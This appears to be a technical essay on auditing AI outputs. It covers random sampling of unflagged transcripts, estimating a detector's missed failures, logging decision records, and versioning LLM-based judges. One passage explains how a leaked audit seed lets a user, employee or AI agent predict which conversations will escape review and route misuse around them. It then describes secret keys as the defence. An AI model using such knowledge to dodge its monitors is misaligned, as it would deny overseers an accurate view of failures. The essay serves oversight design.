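Recommender and advertising companies often use selection rules without chance because randomizing is expensive. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out that the highest bidder always wins in real-time ad auctions, and that business or performance constraints often rule out randomizing. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that several published remedies for missing support fail when the logging policy is fully deterministic. A review pipeline has less reason to avoid randomizing, because reviewing a randomly chosen transcript takes only the expert's time, whereas showing a randomly chosen ad can lose a sale.

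### Estimates near the threshold

Economists have long estimated the effects of deterministic rules by comparing people just above and just below a cutoff. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a method for off-policy evaluation. It replaces the propensity with an approximate propensity, the average probability of an action over a small ball around the context x, in the limit as the ball shrinks. With a single score and a threshold, the approximate propensity of the action above the threshold is 1 for higher scores, 0 for lower ones and 1/2 exactly at the threshold. Contexts near the threshold can then be compared as if the action had been assigned at random.

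The method can identify the value of any policy under three assumptions:

- The average reward of an action changes continuously across the boundary.
- The difference in average reward between any two actions is the same in every context.
- Every action connects to a baseline action through a chain of actions that share boundaries.

If the difference between actions varies with the context, the method estimates it only for cases at the boundary.

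Narita and colleagues applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that offered coupons to recent sign-ups whose predicted response was in the top 80%. Customers selected for coupons spent less than the others, by about 17% of average spending, because the rule tended to favour people who were unlikely to buy. Near the cutoff, a coupon raised spending by an estimated 35% to 92% of the average, depending on the width of the band around the cutoff. The narrowest band contained 2,758 of 89,486 customers, and its estimate of 35% had a standard error of 59 percentage points. The practical question was whether to offer coupons to slightly more people, and the evidence supports doing so.

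The simulations are less informative about how well the method works far from a boundary, because the researchers built constant differences into the data. Even so, when 1% of cases had random actions, adding the data near the boundaries reduced the error only from 0.118 to about 0.113.

A review pipeline also gets no verdict on the transcripts it passes over, whereas Mercari saw what customers spent whether or not they received a coupon. If the pipeline logs a reward of zero for those transcripts, the difference in reward between "review" and "pass over" is the failure rate. The constant-difference assumption would then mean that transcripts fail equally often at every score, which would make the detector useless. For example, if 10% of transcripts just above the threshold were failures, the method would predict 9,900 missed failures instead of 500. The method can still estimate the failure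 rate at the threshold itself, assuming that the rate changes continuously there. That estimate can help an operator decide whether to lower the threshold a little, but it gives no information about failures with scores near zero.

### When a monitor reads every transcript

Expert time is scarce, but experts still need to check a sample of transcripts even if an automated monitor reads all 100,000. The monitor can assign each transcript a probability of failure, and the sum of those probabilities is an estimate of the total number of failures. That estimate is off by the sum of the monitor's errors, which can only be found through expert verdicts. If the monitor gives the 500 missed failures probabilities near zero, the sum leaves them out. AI developers acknowledge that their monitors miss some failures.

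*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from wildlife monitoring. It uses 33,403 camera-trap records from Kenya, of the kind that conservation programmes use to decide payments to landowners. Every record had a species label, and the diversity index calculated from those labels was 8.16, meaning the records were about as diverse as a set of eight equally common species. After experts checked the labels, the index was 4.94, so the original figure was 65% too high.

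A monitor's output is still useful. Lin and colleagues use predictions much as the estimator with the prediction f does, so bad predictions make more audits necessary but cause no bias. Their proof requires every group that still contains unaudited records to have a selection probability above zero. If a company defined a failure as whatever its monitor flags, it could avoid sampling, but the monitor's recall would be 100% by definition.

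### What random review costs

The most practical objection is that random audits spend expert time on harmless transcripts. In the worked example, reviewing a flagged transcript is about 60 times as likely to find a failure as reviewing an unflagged one. The table shows what different audit rates would yield for the 99,000 unflagged transcripts, of which 500 are failures.

| Audit rate | Reviews | Failures found on average | Standard error of the estimate | Relative error |
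|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 198 | 1 | 500 | 100% |
| 1% | 990 | 5 | 222 | 45% |
| 4% | 3,960 | 20 | 110 | 22% |
| 16.7% | 16,500 | 83 | 50 | 10% |

When the audit rate is low, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures the audit finds. The 1% audit nearly doubles the experts' workload and adds only five failures to the 300 they would have found anyway, so it is a poor use of their time if the aim is to catch failures. But the company learns from it that there are probably hundreds more, which it could not learn from flagged transcripts, however many the experts read.

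An audit that finds no failures also limits how many the detector could have missed. If a fraction q of unflagged transcripts are failures, the probability that 990 random reviews all miss them is (1 − q)⁹⁹⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or about 300 transcripts. A company with this result could rule out 500 missed failures, because if there were that many, the audit would have had less than a 1% chance of finding none. But the company could not claim that its detector catches much more than half of all failures, because with 300 known failures and up to 300 missed ones, recall could be as low as 50%.

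Random audits are unlikely to find very rare failures. If only five unflagged transcripts were failures, a 1% audit would miss all of them 95% of the time. A company worried about a handful of catastrophic outputs needs other methods, such as planting known failures to test whether the detector flags them.

News sites have accepted a much larger random share. On Microsoft's MSN homepage, the service that Agarwal and colleagues describe chose the top article at random 33% of the time. It still raised clicks on one part of the page by more than 25% compared with the editors' ordering. Editors had already narrowed the pool to a few dozen good articles, so a random choice did little harm. In AI oversight, reading randomly chosen transcripts seems wasteful because most of them are harmless.

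### Favouring risky outputs while keeping a floor

An operator doesn't have to choose between reading only risky outputs and reading outputs uniformly at random. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out which selection probabilities give the smallest mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. The answer depends on what the designer knows in advance:

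- If the designer knows neither the policy to evaluate nor the rewards, choosing uniformly at random gives the best protection against the worst case.
- If the designer knows the policy but not the rewards, the best protection is to log with that policy.
- If the designer knows both, the best probability for each action is proportional to the target policy's probability multiplied by the square root of the action's probability of reward.

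In their two-item example, users play one item 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. To evaluate a policy that shows the popular item 90% of the time, the best logging policy shows it 96% of the time. To evaluate a policy that shows it 10% of the time, the best logging policy shows it 25% of the time. Logging this way gives a more precise estimate than running the policy being evaluated.

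Oversight is closer to the second case. Recommender operators usually want to evaluate policies that favour popular items, so showing those items more often improves the estimate and pleases users. An estimate of the overall failure rate weights every transcript equally, and most transcripts are harmless. If each review is a choice of which transcript to read, the square-root rule makes the probability of selecting a transcript proportional to the square root of its risk. Flagged transcripts in the example fail about 30% of the time and unflagged ones about 0.5%, so each flagged transcript should be roughly eight times as likely to be read as an unflagged one, rather than a hundred times as likely, as in the original design.

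With the same 1,990 reviews, this rule would assign about 144 to flagged transcripts and 1,846 to unflagged ones. The standard error of the total would fall from 222 to about 168. But experts would find only about 53 failures instead of 305, because most flagged transcripts would go unread. Few companies would accept that, since they review flagged transcripts mainly to deal with the failures. It makes more sense to keep reading every flagged transcript and apply the square-root rule within the audit of unflagged ones.

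The rule also needs estimates of risk, and these may be poor. Douglas and colleagues warn that using very noisy predictions directly can be worse than uniform sampling. They recommend shrinking each prediction toward the average, by more when the predictions are less reliable. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues select from each group of records with a mixture of two probabilities:

π_g = ε · (M_g / Σ M) + (1 − ε) · (M_g σ_g / Σ Mσ)

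M_g is the number of unaudited records in group g, and σ_g is the predicted spread of errors, which is large when the prediction is uncertain. The first part samples groups in proportion to their size, and the second favours groups with uncertain predictions. In the tests of labelling accuracy, ε was 0.3, so no record's selection probability could fall below 30% of its probability under uniform sampling, and no weight could exceed about 3.3 times the uniform weight. Without the first part, a group that the model confidently predicted to be free of errors would have a selection probability of zero, and the audit could never reveal that the prediction was wrong.

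The floor protects against errors in the scores, but it takes audits away from high-scoring transcripts, and how much this sacrifices depends on how good the scores are. Suppose the company keeps its 990 audits but draws 30% of them from all 99,000 unflagged transcripts and the other 70% from the 9,900 with the highest scores. Each high-scoring transcript then has a selection probability of about 0.073, and each of the rest has 0.003.

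| Missed failures among the 9,900 high-scoring transcripts | Standard error, uniform audit | Standard error, mixed audit |
|---|---|---|
| 490 of 500 | 222 | 98 |
| 400 of 500 | 222 | 196 |
| 50 of 500 | 222 | 388 |

The mixed audit more than halves the error if nearly all missed failures have fairly high scores. If the scores are useless, so that the top tenth of transcripts contains only a tenth of the failures, the error is much larger than with uniform sampling. Even then, the estimate is right on average and the failures the audit finds have large weights, so analysts may notice the problem.

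Dropping the floor can look better in the short run. In the middle row of the table, spending all 990 audits on the high-scoring transcripts would give a standard error of only 60, but the estimate would be about 400 because it would leave out the other 100 failures. Including that bias, the typical error would be about 117, still well below the mixed audit's 196. Douglas and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100,000 possible actions. With only 1,000 observations, policies that ignored all but the top 200 or so actions had far lower error than softmax, a common alternative that gives every action some probability.

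This advantage disappears as data accumulate, because more data reduce variance but not bias. If the company averaged 50 similar weeks, the mixed audit's error would fall to about 28 failures a week, while the audit without a floor would still be off by about 100. The reported standard error of the audit without a floor would be less than 9, so nobody reading the log would suspect the bias. Douglas and colleagues restrict most of their theory to logging policies with full support for this reason. They also give a condition under which including an action is certain to reduce the error. For the unflagged transcripts as a single group, that condition requires an audit rate above about 0.2%, the rate at which an audit would find one failure on average. Their results cover simple weighting with yes-or-no rewards, and their evidence comes from proofs and simulations, not live systems.

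Lin and colleagues tested their mixture on four existing datasets that already had correct labels from experts or later corrections. They counted how many audits each method needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, at 95.5% confidence. The figures below are medians over 100 runs, and the confidence intervals in both columns were calculated the same way.

| Dataset | Uniform sampling | Mixture with ε = 0.3 |
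|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife | 814 | 603 |
| CIFAR-10N (photographs) | 980 | 790 |
| ReImageNet (photographs) | 1,539 | 1,394 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in news text) | 293 | 281 |

The savings range from 4% to 26% and are largest where errors are concentrated in groups that the model can learn to recognize. A precision of two percentage points was already too coarse for CleanCoNLL, whose error rate is 1.2%, and would be far too coarse for the transcripts in the worked example, where the unflagged failure rate is 0.5%. The results support mixing in a random share, but they don't show how much the mixture would save when failures are very rare.

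Lin and colleagues also provide an interval that stays valid after every audit. With an ordinary 95% interval, a supervisor who checks the result daily and stops once it looks good has more than a 5% chance of ending with an interval that excludes the truth. Their interval remains valid under this kind of stopping, even if the selection probabilities change as verdicts come in, provided the auditor sets each probability before seeing the next verdict and uses the probability that applied to each draw.

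### Draws that can be replayed

If a selection rule uses chance, someone could pass over an embarrassing transcript and blame the draw. The service that Agarwal and colleagues built makes each random choice reproducible. An exploration policy first turns the context into a probability for each action. A separate layer then picks an action with a pseudorandom generator, which always produces the same random-looking numbers from the same starting value, or seed. The seed combines the event's key with the application's ID. The service uses each generator for only one decision and logs the ID of the policy that supplied the probabilities. Anyone with the log, the stored policy and the code can repeat the draw and should get the same action.

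Including the application's ID prevents two applications with the same event keys from making linked choices, which avoids the problem of layered filters with a common seed. Replaying decisions also helps with debugging. Early in the MSN deployment, engineers correctly identified the cause of a faulty model only after they made the whole process reproducible.

A review pipeline could do the same in three steps:

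1. Once an output is final, the pipeline sets its review probability p and logs it.
2. It combines the output's ID, the name of the audit and a seed, and hashes the result into a number u between 0 and 1.
3. It sends the output to an expert if u is less than p.

An inspector can then recompute u for any output, including those the pipeline did not select, and check that each decision followed the rule. The ID and the seed determine u, so the draw is random only in the sense that u is unrelated to the output's content. That is enough for the weights to work, provided that nobody who can influence the outputs or their IDs knows u in advance.

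Anyone who can read the seed can break this condition. Suppose the audit uses conversation IDs, which users can see, and a fixed seed that has leaked. A user who plans to misuse the model can open a conversation, compute u and see whether the audit will select it. At a 1% rate, the audit will skip 99 conversations in 100, and the user can abandon the other one. The log shows a selection probability of 0.01 for each conversation, but the random audit had no chance of selecting the misuse. If all 500 missed failures came from such users, 990 audits would find none, and the company would wrongly conclude that fewer than 0.3% of unflagged transcripts were failures. An employee whose product is under audit could do the same, as could an AI agent with access to the pipeline's settings.

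Predictable selection hardly matters for a news site, because readers gain nothing by knowing in advance which article will appear. In Agarwal and colleagues' design, the application supplies the event key, so the seed's inputs are not secret. OpenTelemetry's random number is even easier to obtain, since it normally comes from the trace ID. If people have a motive to evade an audit, the seed needs to include a secret key that users, the audited teams and the model cannot access.

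Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the draws, but the operator can solve this by publishing a hash of a long random key before the audit period and the key itself afterwards. The hash doesn't reveal the key, but outsiders can later use it to confirm that the operator didn't swap the key for one that selected a more flattering sample. The operator needs a new key for each period, because anyone can predict draws made with a published key.

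## What detector version, score and threshold add to the probability

The estimate of 800 failures in the worked example is calculated from the experts' verdicts and two weights, 1 and 100, without using the detector's name, scores or threshold. If the company had switched detectors during the week, the estimate would still have been right on average, as long as the log contained the true inclusion probability of every reviewed transcript.

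That is true if the only goal is to estimate the failure rate. But many oversight decisions concern the detector, such as whether a lower threshold would be worth the extra reviews. An inclusion probability of 1 shows that a transcript was certain to reach an expert, but not which detector flagged it or how far its score exceeded the threshold.

The other fields also help people check the recorded probability. With a threshold of 0.8 and an audit rate of 1%, a transcript that scored 0.83 must have a probability of 1, and one that scored 0.75 must have a probability of 0.01. If a software fault wrote 0.01 in every record, the 300 known failures would count as 30,000. Anyone with the scores, the threshold and the audit rate could recompute the correct values.

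### Telling detectors apart

Suppose the company did replace its detector halfway through the week, and that its log includes the version that scored each transcript.

| Detector | Failures flagged | Audited misses | Estimated failures | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 | 2 | 400 | 50% |
| New | 100 | 3 | 400 | 25% |
| Both | 300 | 5 | 800 | 37.5% |

If the company had not recorded the detector version, it could calculate only the bottom row, which describes neither detector. Two and three audited misses are far too few to show that the new detector is worse, but the company can add data from later weeks to each row if it has kept the versions separate. Release dates are a poor substitute for recorded versions because companies often introduce a new version gradually and run both at once.

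Records of the detector version and threshold also help explain sudden changes. If the share of flagged transcripts doubles overnight, the model may have started to fail more often, or someone may have changed the detector or lowered the threshold. The effect of a threshold can also change while the threshold stays the same. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes a tool that sorts job applications into priority tiers using fixed cut-offs on a classifier's scores. As the classifier became more confident, scores moved across the cut-offs, so the tiers changed size even when the applications stayed in the same order.

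### Replaying a threshold

Suppose the threshold in the original example was 0.8, and 2 of the 5 audited misses scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Each audited miss stands for 100 failures, so a threshold of 0.6 would have flagged about 500 of the 800 failures. Suppose also that 3,000 transcripts scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and that 400 transcripts, including 200 of the known failures, scored at least 0.9.

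| Threshold | Transcripts flagged | Failures flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 200 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 (in use) | 1,000 | 300 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 4,000 | about 500 | 62.5% | 12.5% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch about 200 more failures but require 3,000 more reviews, or 15 for each extra failure. The company could not build the table from a log that recorded only whether each transcript was flagged. Such a log would show that the detector missed five audited failures, but not their scores. Those could all have been 0.79 or all 0.01, so recall at a threshold of 0.6 could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%. The company also needs the scores of transcripts that nobody reviewed, because those give the exact number of extra reviews. With only the audited transcripts, it would have to estimate that number from about 30 of them.

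Medical researchers face the same problem with screening tests. Doctors mostly biopsy men whose prostate-specific antigen (PSA) level exceeds a cut-off, often 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancers in men below it. *Beyond PSA* describes a trial of 18,882 men that recommended a biopsy after seven years to every participant who had not been diagnosed with prostate cancer, whatever his PSA level. The researchers could then compare cut-offs of 1.1, 2.1, 3.1 and 4.1 ng/ml.

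Such comparisons are often imprecise because few of the people biopsied had negative tests. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe 500 people screened for cancer. Biopsies of 75 of the 100 with abnormal scans found 50 cancers, and biopsies of 40 of the 400 with normal scans found 5. Among people who had biopsies, the scan's recall is 91%. Correcting for the selection lowers it to 57%, but the corrected recall would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found 2 cancers instead of 5. In simulated studies of 5,000 people with 10% biopsied, the corrected measure of accuracy across all thresholds was close to the truth on average, but varied about as much as in a study of 100 people who all had biopsies. Cronin and Vickers call the standard corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives. Since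 the bias was small, the remedy is more audits rather than a different formula.

Having only five audited misses leaves just as much doubt about recall. Two of the five scored above 0.6, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 85% for the share of all misses that score above 0.6. Even if the total of 800 were exact, recall at a threshold of 0.6 could be anywhere from about 41% to 91%.

Scores help the company decide where to add audits. If it audited 10% instead of 1% of the 3,000 transcripts that scored between 0.6 and 0.8, the standard error of that group's estimated failure count would fall from about 141 to 42, and experts would have to read only 270 more transcripts.

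A company can also choose a target recall and look for the threshold that achieves it. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) gives algorithms that do this with a weighted sample of labels. In the example, 90% recall means flagging 720 failures, which requires a threshold low enough to include all five audited misses. The threshold would then depend on a single score, the lowest of the five, so the algorithms use confidence bounds instead of the raw estimate.

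Labels collected to evaluate a classifier at one threshold can be useful for evaluating it at others. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) sampled images for a threshold of 0.1, then used the same labels for thresholds from 0.02 to 0.5. The estimates of F1, which combines precision and recall, remained good but were slightly worse at higher thresholds.

None of this requires calibrated scores. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses models' often overconfident ratings of their own answers only to sort the answers into groups, then draws a random sample from each group. With 200 labels, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy had a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when groups were sampled in proportion to their size, and 4.6 points when every group received the same number of labels. Sampling without groups would have given an error of about 2.8 points,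 so the scores helped only a little, and splitting the labels equally made the estimate less accurate.

To evaluate a detector built after the log was made, the company has to run it on the reviewed transcripts, so it must keep their text as well as their scores. Schultzberg and Ottens (2024), in *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems*, describe two ways to collect model results for evaluation at Spotify. Engineers can log everything a model would need as input and reconstruct its results later, or they can run several models on each live query and log all the results. Reconstruction can evaluate models built after the log was made, but it goes wrong more easily in a complex system whose contents and models keep changing. Schultzberg and Ottens recommend checking that a reconstruction of the live model matches its logged results, and that repeating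 the reconstruction gives the same results.

### What counts as a version

A score of 0.7 from one version of a detector may mean something different from a score of 0.7 from another, so an analyst should replay a threshold only within a version. The version therefore has to identify everything that could change the score of the same transcript. For a language model used as a detector, this includes:

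- the model snapshot, meaning one fixed set of weights
- the prompt, including the policy text that defines a failure
- the decoding settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words
- the preprocessing, including how the pipeline shortens long transcripts
- the code that turns the model's reply into a score or flag

A detector's verdicts can depend as much on its policy text as on its model. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had language models judge whether records of AI agents' actions were safe. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. A judge should respond to that change, but some edits that kept the policy's meaning also changed verdicts. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning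 the same prompt did. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and notes about a review committee changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. A company should therefore record the detector's version in its log, not in the prompt.

The reply format can also change a detector's verdict. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, asked GPT-4.1 which of two answers to each of 500 prompts was better. Asking for the verdict without reasoning changed the outcome in 41.6% of cases, although that version of the request also left out some other instructions. In an early stage of Ayyagari's *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the program that collected Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts couldn't read about 24% of them. If a review pipeline treats unreadable replies as "not flagged", those transcripts can reach experts only through the random audit, so the rule for handling such replies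 is part of the detector version.

Truncation and preprocessing can make a transcript look safe when the relevant part never reached the detector. A detector that receives only the first 8,000 words can't flag a failure that comes later. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's content classifier, explains that some harm categories work only for text, and that the classifier scores images 0 in those categories. In the log, that 0 would look like a confident judgment that the image was harmless.

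### Why a hosted model's name is not a version

Many detectors run on another company's servers, and the operator chooses one by name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update a model's weights, safety policies and infrastructure without changing the address customers use. OpenAI's guide warns that the company plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, so rules based on the scores may need recalibration. The guide's sample result names the model only as "omni-moderation-latest", so an operator who logged that name would not know which model had produced the scores. According to OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the same service, operators can request a dated snapshot instead. The sample result also contains a flag and a score for each category but no threshold.

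Researchers also forget to record the version. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the requests named "jev-latest", and the main runs did not log which version answered. A separate test on the same day logged version 1.13.0 for all 2,250 replies. The main runs probably used the same version, but a longer project could not rely on such a check.

Even a dated model name doesn't specify everything that could affect a score. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returned with some replies to identify the configuration behind them. They sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names over two months. Each name had between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and one dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 had 163. A new fingerprint doesn't show that the model's answers changed, since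 OpenAI doesn't publish what the fingerprint covers. OpenAI has also deprecated the fingerprint and left it out of its newer interface.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of real changes. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its next word. These vary a little between requests, so the researchers tested whether the averages had shifted. They found 37 likely changes. In tests on models they altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of further training, and at GPT-4.1's prices it would cost about 14 cents a year. An operator could monitor its own detector this way, but only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned the probabilities.

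An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can record a hash of the weights, which changes if anyone alters them. With a hosted detector, the operator can at best request a dated snapshot and log the name, the time and any identifier returned with the score.

### Detectors that vary between runs

A detector's scores can vary between runs even when its version is fixed. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but Chauvin and colleagues explain that a reply can still depend on which processor handles the request and which other requests the server is processing at the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two models changed their verdicts on repeated trials. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

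Weng and colleagues' results are the closest to a review pipeline, since their judges gave verdicts of safe or unsafe. Two identical runs at temperature zero disagreed on 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger and more capable model, was only slightly lower, at 6.3%. Ayyagari found rates from 0.13% to 9.7% per item across four judges. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of 774 cases.

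Yorke found much more variation. Rerunning GPT-4.1 with the same instructions changed 21.2% of outcomes, although the overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Her task had three possible outcomes (a win for either answer, or a tie), so small shifts could change the outcome more easily. The outcome changed for 43% of the prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties, but for only about 5% of those with the largest margins. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, every verdict that changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A pipeline that flags 1% of its transcripts would probably see fewer changes overall than these benchmarks, mostly in transcripts that score close to the threshold.

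Suppose the detector would flag a particular transcript on 60% of runs. The transcript's overall probability of review is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.604, so the company could give it a weight of 1/0.604, or about 1.66, however it reached review. The company could instead use the probability given the flag that the detector actually raised. The weight is then 1 if the detector flagged the transcript and 100 if it did not and the audit selected it. If the transcript is a failure, its average contribution to the total is

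0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.01 × 100 = 1

which is correct, as is 0.604 × 1/0.604 = 1. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, prove the general result for logs that combine several policies. An analyst can weight each entry by the probability under the policy that produced it or by the average probability across the policies. Both estimates are right on average, and the variance with the average probability is never larger.

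The variance of this transcript's contribution is 39.6 with weights of 1 and 100, and 0.66 with the overall probability. But if 50 of the 800 failures were like it, using the overall probability for all 50 would reduce the standard error of the total only from 222 to about 218, because most of the uncertainty comes from failures that the detector almost never flags. Weights of 1 and 100 are more practical, because to learn the 60% the company would have to run the detector dozens of times on each such transcript.

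To use the weights of 1 and 100, the company has to store the flag from the run that decided whether the transcript went to review. Without it, an analyst can't tell which weight applies, and rerunning the detector may give a different answer. The analyst also has to use one method throughout, because giving this transcript a weight of 1.66 when the detector flags it and 100 when the audit selects it would count the failure about 1.4 times on average.

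Testing a different threshold on past transcripts also requires the score from the run that decided whether to flag each one. If the pipeline runs the detector three times and flags a transcript when at least two scores reach the threshold, the log must include all three scores, because the middle one determines which other thresholds would have flagged the transcript.

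## The record to write for each review decision

A review pipeline should write a decision record for each output when it decides whether to send that output for expert review. The expert's verdict may take days, so it goes into a second record with the same ID. The example values below are for an audited transcript from the worked example, assuming a threshold of 0.8 and an audit rate of 1%.

| Decision record | Example value | Calculation it permits | Loss without it |
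|---|---|---|---|
| Item ID | t-48213 | Matching the verdict to its weight | Verdicts have no weights |
| Frame ID | all outputs, 2026 week 45 | Dividing by the right N (100,000) | The failure rate has no reliable denominator |
| Stratum and cluster | unflagged; conversation c-907 | Standard errors | Several failures in one conversation look independent |
| Decision time | 3 November, 14:03:07 | Finding the settings in force; timing the wait for a verdict | Nobody can tell which verdicts are late |
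| Detector input | stored copy, hash 9f2c… | Running a new detector on the same text | Nobody can test later detectors on past failures |
| Detector version | d-14 | Recall of each detector | Recall is an average over detectors |
| Score | 0.31 | Recall at other thresholds | Only the current threshold has a recall estimate |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Recomputing the flag | Wrong flags go unnoticed |
| Routes | audit | Combining routes, or using the audit alone | Outputs with two routes get the wrong weight |
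| Probability at each stage | storage 1, audit 0.01 | Inclusion probability (0.01) and weight (100) | The number of missed failures is unknown |
| Random draw | 0.00412 | Checking that the draw was below 0.01 | Nobody can check that the draw decided the selection |
| Seed reference | key for week 45 | Repeating the draw | Inspectors must trust the logged draw |
| Selection-rule version | r-22 | Recomputing the probabilities | Faulty probabilities are hard to correct |
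| Test marker | no | Excluding failures planted as tests | Each planted failure in the audit adds 100 to the estimate |

The seed reference identifies the secret key without containing it. The verdict record repeats the item ID and adds four entries, one of which identifies the rubric, the written definition experts use to decide what counts as a failure.

| Verdict record | Example value | Calculation it permits | Loss without it |
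|---|---|---|---|
| Review status | completed | The share of selected outputs that experts read | Skipped transcripts look like passed-over ones |
| Reviewer and rubric version | reviewer 7, rubric 5 | Failure rates by reviewer and definition | A stricter rubric looks like a worse model |
| Verdict | failure | The number of failures | There is nothing to weight |
| Verdict date | 9 November | The time each verdict took | Quick verdicts may dominate early estimates |

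A flagged transcript from the same week would share the frame, detector version, threshold, key, rule and rubric. The other entries might look like this:

| Field | Flagged transcript | Audited transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Item ID | t-48190 | t-48213 |
| Stratum and cluster | flagged; c-898 | unflagged; c-907 |
| Decision time | 3 November, 13:58:41 | 3 November, 14:03:07 |
| Detector input | stored copy, hash 41be… | stored copy, hash 9f2c… |
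| Score | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Routes | flag | audit |
| Probability at each stage | storage 1, flag 1 | storage 1, audit 0.01 |
| Random draw | 0.73158 | 0.00412 |
| Test marker | no | no |
| Review status | completed | completed |
| Reviewer | 3 | 7 |
| Verdict | failure | failure |
| Verdict date | 4 November | 9 November |
| Resulting weight | 1 | 100 |

The pipeline runs the audit's random draw for every output, so the flagged transcript has a draw recorded even though it was certain to reach an expert. If the draw had been below 0.01, the route entry would be "flag and audit" and the weight would still be 1.

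Some probabilities don't exist yet when the pipeline writes the decision record. If the queue overflows two days later and the company picks two thirds of the waiting transcripts at random, it should add a new entry recording the draw's result and its probability of 2/3. Editing the original record would destroy the evidence of what the audit first selected.

### Recording at the moment of decision

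Agarwal and colleagues built a Microsoft system called the Decision Service. When its software library chooses an article, it also sends the log a message with the event's key, the context, the action and the action's probability. The researchers chose this design because they had seen problems when engineers assembled the record later.

Some systems log a reader's browsing history as a link to a database entry, which another process may change before anyone uses the log. To measure the effect, the researchers took a day of MSN data and replaced the browsing history in 20% of the training records with default values. A policy's estimated click rate during training then differed by a factor of 1.2 from its estimated rate on intact test data. With correct records, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

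A link to a live conversation would cause the same trouble in a review pipeline. The user might add or delete messages, and the expert would then judge text that the detector never processed. A stored copy prevents this. A hash takes a few dozen bytes and shows whether the text has changed, but nobody can recover the original text from it to read or to run through a new detector.

Other systems log the pipeline's final output instead of what the algorithm chose. MSN's editors sometimes lock a story in place, such as during breaking news, and a typical log would then pair the editors' story with the probability of the algorithm's choice. In a review pipeline, a manager might remove a selected transcript from the queue because it came from an important customer. If the pipeline logs only the transcripts that reach experts, this one looks as if the audit never selected it. The company should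 keep the original decision and log the removal as a separate event, with the name of whoever ordered it.

### Joining verdicts later by key

At MSN, servers choose an article and report the choice, while readers' browsers report the clicks. The two messages reach the log by different paths and at different times. Both contain the event's key, so a separate component can join them into a complete record.

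Expert verdicts also usually come from a separate review tool. The tool needs only the item's ID and text, so the company can hide the detector's score and the route from experts, who might otherwise defer to the detector. If a second expert disagrees with the first, the tool can send another verdict under the same ID without overwriting the first one.

The separation also matters if the company trains a new detector on the log. Agarwal and colleagues warn that engineers sometimes accidentally include the logged choice or its probability among a model's inputs. Neither exists when the model makes a new decision. A detector trained with the route as an input would have the same problem, because the pipeline sets the route only after the detector has scored the transcript.

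### Waiting the same time for every verdict

A sensational headline may attract clicks within seconds, while a long article attracts them more slowly. A system that learns from each click as it arrives will temporarily overrate the headline. The Decision Service therefore holds every record for the same period, starting when the log first receives the event's key. MSN set this period to 10 minutes. If no click arrives in that time, the service records a reward of 0.

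Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of skipping this step by moving the clicks on two popular articles ahead of the rest. The policy's estimated performance in training was then 1.3 times its performance on test data. The ratio rose to 1.7 when the learning algorithm gave every new record the same influence instead of gradually reducing it.

Verdicts can arrive just as unevenly. Suppose experts quickly recognise most failures among the 1,000 flagged transcripts but take longer to clear sound ones. After two days they might have finished 240 of the 300 failures and only 160 of the 700 sound transcripts. The detector's precision would appear to be 60%, but it will be 30% once all the reviews are finished. A company can avoid this error by waiting 14 days after each decision before calculating anything, provided that experts finish nearly all reviews in that time.

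A review pipeline should record a missing verdict as "not completed" instead of copying the default reward of 0. A reader who doesn't click within 10 minutes has probably ignored the article, but a missing verdict doesn't mean that a transcript is sound. If one of the five failures in the audit is still waiting for an expert on day 14, counting it as sound lowers the estimate of missed failures from 500 to 400. If the status is "not completed", the company can treat the transcript like one that reviewers skipped.

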